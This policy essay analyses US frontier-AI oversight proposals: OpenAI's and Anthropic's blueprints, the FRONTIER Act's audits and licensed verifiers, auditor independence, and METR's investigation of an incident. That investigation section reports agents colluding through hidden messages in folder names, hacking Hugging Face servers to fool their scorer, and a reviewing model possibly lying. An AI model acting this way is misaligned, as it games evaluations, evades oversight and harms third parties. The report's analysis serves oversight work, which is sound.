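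Khan thinks OpenAI's deadline rule reverses the usual logic of precaution, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. If CAISI can't block a release, the remaining pressures are publicity and later lawsuits. She thinks these would be adequate for much of the framework but not for catastrophes, which no court can undo.

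OpenAI's reluctance to let CAISI block releases is still defensible. The company wants several sources of expertise and no single gatekeeper, and Khan accepts that it is legitimate to try to keep one government censor from standing between a company and its customers. Reports that CAISI's staff answer informally to the White House make that concern more serious. They are a weaker objection to Anthropic's version, in which a court might have to approve the ban.

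### What the blueprint takes for granted

Mandatory evaluations also need agreed methods, and Khan's main criticism is that OpenAI's blueprint relies on methods and institutions that nobody has built. There is no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and even tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons lack agreed methods. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although several of its proposed duties depend on the term. Agreeing on such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government had not settled which incidents companies must report.

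OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem, since it wants CAISI to grow first and take on new duties gradually. But Khan warns that Congress could quickly pass the easy parts, especially those displacing state laws, and then wait years for the methods and assessors the federal system needs.

CAISI would develop the missing measures with the companies it was measuring, using some data they supplied. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their help, because they have much of the expertise. She wants CAISI to keep the final say over the content of its methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them. Otherwise a law that looked neutral would depend on tests the industry had shaped, and would give those tests the government's authority.

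Khan questions whether the country needs private assessors. Governments usually rely on accredited private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do, as with the cloud computing services that US agencies buy, but there are only about five frontier developers. A government team might be quicker to set up than a new industry of certified firms, would be closer to the classified information, and would not depend on fees from the companies it assessed.

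This is a strong argument for trying government assessment first. CAISI's 40 or so evaluations suggest that even a small agency can handle a fair number of models, though evaluating what a model can do takes less work than assessing a company's security and internal practices. The workload could also grow quickly, because each developer has many versions of its models and many internal uses for them. Khan therefore thinks a mix of public and private assessors is reasonable, but that OpenAI should have justified its preference for private ones.

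A government team would still have to recruit specialists. Khan reads the draft Great American AI Act as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. The main difficulty would be paying scarce specialists and building classified computing facilities, since running the tests is comparatively cheap. Many of the specialists would come from frontier developers and might hope to return. OpenAI encourages such temporary moves into government but doesn't propose conflict-of-interest rules, which Khan considers essential. Private assessors face the same shortage of specialists, so it is not a reason to prefer them.

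### The companies' interests

Both companies would gain from parts of what they propose. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it benefits if neither the tester nor a missed deadline can hold up a release. A single federal law would also spare it from complying with several state laws. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety is narrow and convenient, because it leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which impose continuing costs on a company with products to sell. She adds that compulsory evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier.

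Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would similarly accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt small companies, which weakens the first accusation, but a growing rival would face the full burden of the rules once it crossed them.

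These motives suggest where the proposals might be flawed, but they don't establish that they are. Nobody has to trust the company that wrote a deadline rule to check whether the rule would let untested models through. Khan sets aside why OpenAI published its blueprint and asks what would make it work, and her criticisms are more useful to a legislator than an accusation of self-interest would be. Developers also know practical details about testing that outsiders need, such as how much access an evaluator must have.

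Some provisions would also burden the companies that proposed them. Anthropic wants fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and would not let compliance shield a developer from lawsuits. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reports that the company repeated its support for a legal power to block unsafe releases while protesting against an emergency government order that had led it to shut down two of its own models. OpenAI rejects blanket legal protection and accepts yearly audits. These concessions deserve some credit, but a company risks little by endorsing a law it doesn't expect to pass, and Axios judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Amodei has promised substantial financial backing for the proposal, which makes the endorsement more expensive but also gives the company more influence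 over the result.

The organisations that wrote to the Senate have no stake in the companies and also support mandatory standards and independent evaluation, so the case for those measures doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI or Anthropic. But they want states to keep the right to go further than federal law, whereas OpenAI wants Congress to override state rules on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic would accept a limited override, but only by a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes.

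## How the FRONTIER Act would divide the work

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would divide the work among developers, private verifiers and the federal government. Developers would write their own safety frameworks. Verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks and safeguards were good enough. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements. The bill is not law, but its text is detailed enough to show how well these parts would fit together.

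### From a broad draft to a narrower bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the bill's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft in early June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft was 269 pages long and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* described the White House, by contrast, as sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

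Seven weeks later the two sponsors, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the draft's part on frontier AI as a separate 74-page bill. The bill splits the draft's six-monthly check into a yearly compliance audit for large developers and a continuing adequacy assessment for the very largest.

It also drops the draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls these the draft's best-thought-out provision because they covered the whole industry and employees could not sign them away. Under the new bill, according to the essay, an employee could report an incident to the government but would have no new protection against being fired for it.

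### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies, and are recalculated on the first day of each month. Developers in each tier must also meet the obligations of all the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What the tier adds |
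|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
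| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

A transparency report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. A small developer may have little to report, because the report covers assessments made under a safety framework, and only large developers need a framework.

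The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for a large developer works out to less than $17 million a year, compared with $500 million in SB 53. The Act would therefore reach well-funded companies with modest sales, on which SB 53 places fewer requirements. But a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests, so one that had spent $5 billion on its models and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

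The new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. This seems to conflict with the bill's instruction to set them at levels that capture the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If efficiency gains let a company build a dangerous model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the official would need a new act of Congress to cover it.

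### What developers would have to report

The bill would fix the gap in SB 53 that the attack on Hugging Face exposed, because a loss of control or a theft of model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the term would very likely cover agents that escaped from a closed test and hacked another company.

A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. A large developer would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless the two agreed on another schedule.

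*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Jay Obernolte's announcement of the bill, quotes cosponsor Erin Houchin citing that week's escape as something that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would only partly achieve this. Incident reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could request them, but Congress would get a yearly report of anonymized, combined information, beginning in 2028. Under the bill, the government would have learned about the Hugging Face attack within days, but the public might still have had to rely on OpenAI and the victim for information.

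A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A company with revenue of $8 billion over 36 months takes in about $7.3 million a day, so a single continuing violation could cost it up to a seventh of its revenue each day. SB 53 has the same $1 million maximum but doesn't expressly multiply it by the day.

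### The compliance audit

Each year a large developer would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would need demonstrated competence and staff or contractors who understood the safety of frontier models, but not a licence. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would get timely access to all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, although the developer could require the auditor to read documents on the premises without taking notes or copies.

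The audit report would state whether the developer had "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The main problem with auditing company-written rules is that companies have a reason to keep them vague. The "substantially complied" standard would reduce this problem, because a company that promised 40 hours of outside testing and delivered 36 could still get a favourable report. The company could still be in breach of the bill, however, which separately requires developers to comply with their frameworks and makes no allowance for small lapses.

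The bill would also require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, which could prevent vague commitments such as a promise to test only "where appropriate". Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that frameworks must conform to these requirements, but the bill itself is less clear. The section that lists what developers must put in a framework, and penalises them for violations, doesn't mention the minimum requirements, which are in a different section. A court would probably treat them as binding, but adding one sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

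A supporter whose statement appears on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions. The provisions are unclear on redaction. Under one clause, officials who ask for the compliance audit get a redacted copy, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

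### Six months with a licensed verifier

The IVO would have to go further and judge whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, for models the developer used internally as well as those it released. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. Security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

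The IVO would report at least every six months, on a schedule it chooses, and would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore couldn't negotiate over the official report's wording before the government saw it, though the bill doesn't bar the IVO and the developer from discussing drafts.

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a developer's defences against hackers who misuse its model are too weak, and recommends withholding one feature until they improve. Events would then run as follows:

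1. By 15 March, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. It proposes to keep the feature and watch for suspicious accounts.
2. By 22 March, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough. It decides that it isn't.
3. By 31 March, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

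If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether a developer had made the recommended fixes.

But the bill doesn't clearly oblige the developer to withhold the feature. Its list of duties that carry a penalty if violated includes hiring an IVO, giving it access and responding to its reports, but not making the fixes it recommends. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears in a list of rules for overseeing IVOs, so it may refer only to corrections that an IVO must make. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. If the safeguards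 were inadequate but catastrophe wasn't imminent, the developer could apparently proceed without fixing them.

### How an IVO would get and lose its licence

An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them, how it would keep up with changes in technology, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the required standard. The second condition is demanding if read literally, because an IVO can recommend safeguards but can't make a developer adopt them.

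Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified have fallen short of the required standard.
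- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

An IVO could keep its licence after a model fell short if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would give IVOs a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. It might also encourage them to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations that distract from the serious ones, but that seems a smaller danger than a verifier staying silent to please its client.

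The main threat to an IVO would be losing its licence, because the bill would shield IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. An injured person, or the family of someone who died, would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Unlike the first version of SB 813, the FRONTIER Act contains no such shield for developers. Fathom, the would-be verifier behind SB 813, welcomed the federal bill, describing it as a way to build a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers.

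That marketplace could take some time to appear. A very large developer would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. If the first IVO got its licence that October, developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are.

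### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO applies a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It requires safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how probable and how large each is. The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as SB 53.

The test compares expected benefits with *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe after the safeguards are in place and *L* is the loss it would cause. A model with expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion. Adding a $100 million safeguard that cut the chance to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss by $9 billion, but the test wouldn't require it because the model already passes.

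Under the same arithmetic, a more useful model is allowed to be more dangerous. If the expected benefits rose to $120 billion, the model could carry a 10% chance of the same disaster and still pass. Many people would reject that trade-off, particularly if the benefits went mostly to the company and its customers while other people bore the risk. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or how to compare them with lives.

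There is a reasonable case for some kind of balancing. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk might forbid every frontier model, even one that helped researchers find new medicines. A rule based on risk alone would still need someone to choose the limit. But lawmakers could have asked whether the benefits of each further safeguard outweighed its drawbacks, or combined the balancing test with a maximum acceptable chance of disaster.

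Congress would choose the test, but an IVO would usually apply it. The IVO would have to estimate future benefits, probably using the developer's figures, and risks for which there may be no record. One IVO might count the medicines that a model could help to discover, while another might count only uses that customers had already demonstrated. The two could reach opposite conclusions about identical safeguards, and developers would have a reason to prefer the more optimistic IVO.

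The Under Secretary could limit this freedom by rejecting a plan or by setting minimum requirements for assessments, including rules on what counts as a benefit and how to treat uncertain risks. If the Under Secretary left these questions open, private verifiers would decide how much danger the public should accept, a decision Hadfield and Clark wanted to leave to government.

### Two developers on either side of the line

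Two hypothetical companies, C and D, have both trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Over the past 36 months, Company C had revenue of $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI, while Company D had revenue of $2 billion and spent $12 billion.

| | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | $15 billion | $12 billion |
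| Tier | Very large | Large |
| Compliance audits each year | One | One |
| Summaries of internal risk each year | Usually four | Usually four |
| IVO reports each year | At least two | None |

D spends 80% as much on AI as C does, and six times what it earns. Its models may be as capable as C's. D is still exempt from the IVO duty because its revenue is below $5 billion, even though its spending is well above the $10 billion threshold. An auditor would check whether D followed its framework, and D would have to explain in the framework how it used outsiders to assess its safeguards, but no one with a licence would have to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

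Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the bill, argues that linking coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development keeps red tape away from start-ups. This is a good reason to exempt a company with a small budget, but D can afford $12 billion for AI development and could surely pay for a verifier. It may also be under more pressure than C to release a model quickly, because it has to recoup heavy spending. If D's total revenue later passed $5 billion, it would have 90 days to hire an IVO, but by then it might have released several models without one. Basing the top tier on spending alone would cover companies like D without affecting small ones.

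### Who would do what

The bill gives most of the five governance functions to more than one party. Researchers and civil society would have some part in three of the five, but no decision would require their agreement.

| Function | Who would perform it | Role of researchers and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Congress sets the benefit test; the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements; developers write frameworks; IVOs propose methods | Comment on draft rules |
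| Checking | Compliance auditors and IVOs, under the Under Secretary's supervision | Work for an IVO, take on part of an assessment, or apply for a licence; experts may advise on licences |
| Deciding on release | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | None |
| Enforcing | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in | Report incidents, with no right to sue |
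| Hearing challenges | Commerce Department and courts, for developers subject to emergency orders | No forum in the bill for affected people |

Researchers would have more opportunities to take part than the public groups. For instance, an IVO could hire a university laboratory to test whether a model helped with biological weapons, but the IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment. The expert panels might also include academics, but the bill doesn't specify who must sit on them or reserve places for consumer groups or unions.

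Under the bill, a hospital association worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks could comment on the rules, read the redacted reports and tell the government about an incident. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' incident reports but could ignore those from the public. The association would have none of the three powers that tripartism would give it, and the bill would also fail Talpin's stricter test of co-governance.

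Outside groups influenced the drafting. Scott Peters, another cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping to improve the June draft. The consumer group Public Knowledge supported the bill, and Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* quotes the group's call for binding rules before and after a model's release. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the bill's override of state safeguards and its lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. Anyone can submit an incident report under the bill, but an employee might want to report something else, such as a developer that had misled its auditor.

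The bill also gives few details about the public authority at the centre of the scheme. The draft had given most of these duties to the director of CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, observes that the July bill never mentions CAISI and puts the new Under Secretary in control of nearly everything. Its author doubts that CAISI will work well in the near future but would be surprised if a new office did better. The bill creates the post in a single definition and provides no budget for licensing and supervising IVOs, although the Under Secretary could charge developers for the cost of registration. The Under Secretary would need a large, expert staff to write three sets of rules in 180 days, license a new profession and review its reports.

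### The November revisions

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of an updated bill. The changes include guaranteed access for evaluators, government assignment of evaluators to developers, corrective orders and a new office. According to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the full text was still to come, so the exact terms were not yet settled.

These changes respond to several weaknesses in the July version. If the government assigned the evaluators, Company C couldn't choose the IVO with the most generous view of its benefits. A corrective order could require the developer in the March example to withhold the risky feature, even if no disaster was imminent. The evaluator's advice would then be much more powerful, and the developer would have more need of a fair way to contest a mistake. A new office could handle the Under Secretary's duties properly if Congress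 paid for enough specialists. Guaranteed access would strengthen a right that the July bill already gave auditors and IVOs, subject to the developer's security rules.

The bill has moved slowly through Congress. It was introduced as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September markup, the session where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted new language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

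OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in mid-September, including its requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The next day, Trahan and a colleague urged House leaders to act on AI immediately (Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had yet reached the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Two months later, Trahan was still revising her bill.

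## Can auditors stay independent of the companies they check?

The Illinois law, SB 813 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act all have the developer choose and pay its auditor. Even if the fee can't depend on the result, a strict auditor could lose the next contract. The November revisions would have the government assign evaluators instead.

Sceptics predict that auditors who want to keep a client will give it the benefit of the doubt. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article in an accountants' trade magazine, Germer (2026) warned that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without "truly independent verification". Defenders of private verification, such as Ball, expect auditors to protect their licences and reputations, because a certificate from a firm known to be lax is worth little. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues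 are more pessimistic, arguing that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

These predictions are easiest to test in an industry where someone else can repeat the auditor's measurements.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

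The system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

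The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
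3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant would pass without raising suspicion.

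| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This is strong evidence against both the case for the old system and the view that no incentives can make auditors impartial.

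About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, and air pollution hardly differed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if extreme readings are capped.

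The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

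### What carries over to AI

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. They argue that the parts reinforce one another. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them, even with rechecks. And without rechecks, an assigned auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

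An AI law could easily require that auditors be assigned at random and paid centrally, but rechecks are harder to carry over from pollution audits. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Similarly, a second AI auditor could confirm that a developer ran a promised test, or repeat the test on the same version of the model. But if two auditors disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, there may be no measurement that settles the matter. A bonus for agreeing with the recheck could then encourage auditors to guess what their colleagues would conclude.

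The audit market for frontier AI is also much smaller than Gujarat's, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. There are only about five frontier developers and perhaps a handful of organisations able to assess them. If only three auditors were qualified, random assignment would keep selecting the same ones. Each auditor would also need far longer to understand a frontier developer than to sample a factory's waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need to do a lot of work to learn about a client.

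Reputation might be a stronger safeguard in a small market, where each auditor has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but add that even in very concentrated markets in the United States, reports have not stayed reliable without public oversight.

The regulator's record of punishing polluters also matters. An honest AI audit may change little if nobody acts on it. Under SB 813, for instance, a damning report would not by itself stop a release or lead to a fine.

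### Lessons from finance

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of how this affects ratings. One examined a single agency where two teams had judged the same complex debt products. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the agency's business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had people who could judge the risk, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain the worse ratings.

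The other study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake.

Reformers have mostly left the choice of auditor with the client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of US public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may audit these companies and can investigate and fine the auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Other rules limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings in advance, so that a disappointed borrower was less able to withhold payment.

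In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the July FRONTIER Act would not fundamentally change them either, since it would license and supervise verifiers but let developers hire them.

### How METR investigated the Hugging Face attack

An investigator who takes no fee can still depend on a company, as the inquiry into OpenAI's agents showed.

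OpenAI traces the events to May, when agents that couldn't complete their training tasks began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

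The next day, agents found a new way to communicate, by writing messages in folder names. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and during the intrusion they downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers.

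Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to address questions and gaps in the data. The three received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

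OpenAI kept control over several parts of the work:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had asked METR to add. As well as the company's safeguards and response, the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.
- **Evidence.** The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.
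- **Publication.** METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and withheld some details of how the unreleased model was trained and used.

METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admitted that its investigators knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators nevertheless stood by their conclusions.

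A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to what he called an independent audit. METR itself had said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

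The commenter overstates the case. METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and it explained the limits of its own work in detail. In October, according to its *Updates* page, METR published the results of a three-week test in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. That suggests METR could keep its access without softening its criticism. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a critic during a routine audit.

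### What the $400,000 in credits means

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 in credits to run OpenAI's models during the inquiry. METR says it relies on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it makes significant use of their free tokens, the units of text that models process.

The credits are poor evidence that OpenAI bought a favourable report. The investigators used them to analyse the transcripts. They were worth less than 0.6% of the about $71 million in commitments METR had raised in the six months to August, so METR could probably have paid for them itself.

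METR's dependence on OpenAI's permission was more serious. OpenAI raised METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without that increase, six days would have been far too short to process so much material. A less cooperative developer could have kept the lower limit, and METR might not have been able to buy a higher one with its own money.

The credits also paid for the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Investigators could have compared its answers with those of another company's model, but OpenAI would then have had to trust a rival with its secrets. Running a downloadable model on OpenAI's own computers might avoid that problem, though such a model might be less capable.

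### When honesty pays

An auditor paid by the company it checks can lose money by being strict. In a hypothetical case, a client is worth $100 million in future profit to its auditor. The auditor has a 10% chance of losing the client if it writes a lenient report and a 50% chance if it writes a strict one. The strict report therefore costs the auditor an expected (0.5 − 0.1) × $100 million = $40 million.

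A lenient report could cost the auditor its licence, which is worth $300 million. If *p* is the chance that the regulator catches the auditor and revokes the licence, honesty pays when:

*p* × $300 million > $40 million

*p* must therefore be more than about 13%. The result changes a great deal with the auditor's relationship to its clients.

| Who chooses the auditor | Expected cost of strictness | Chance of losing the licence above which honesty pays |
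|---|---|---|
| The developer | $40 million | About 13% |
| The developer, and two similar clients react in the same way | $120 million | 40% |
| The government, but strictness still raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 15% | $5 million | About 2% |
| The government, and the developer has no influence | Nothing | Zero |

Suppose the regulator rechecks 20% of reports, as in Gujarat, and a recheck exposes leniency half the time. Even if the regulator revokes the licence of every auditor it catches, a lenient auditor has only a 10% chance of losing its licence. That is too low to make honesty more profitable than leniency if the developer chooses the auditor, but more than enough if the government does. Rechecking 30% of reports would raise the chance to 15% and make honesty more profitable in both cases, as long as no other clients were watching.

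The calculation leaves out career incentives and professional pride, which would keep many auditors honest even when honesty loses them money. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR competes directly with frontier developers for staff. An auditor's employee who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it, even if the government assigned the audit. An unpaid investigator such as METR risks losing future access rather than a $100 million client.

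### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A developer can't choose a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | The auditor may lack the right expertise, and each new one must learn the company's systems |
| Pooled fees | The client doesn't control the auditor's income | Developers pay a levy, and officials have to set a fee that covers proper work |
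| Rotation | Auditors have less time to grow close to a client | The new auditor loses its predecessor's knowledge, and more people learn the company's secrets |
| Rechecks | Lenient auditors are more likely to be caught | Fully repeating one audit in five adds about a fifth to the work |
| Auditor liability | Careless work is expensive even if the regulator does nothing | Insurance raises fees, and small nonprofits may leave the field |
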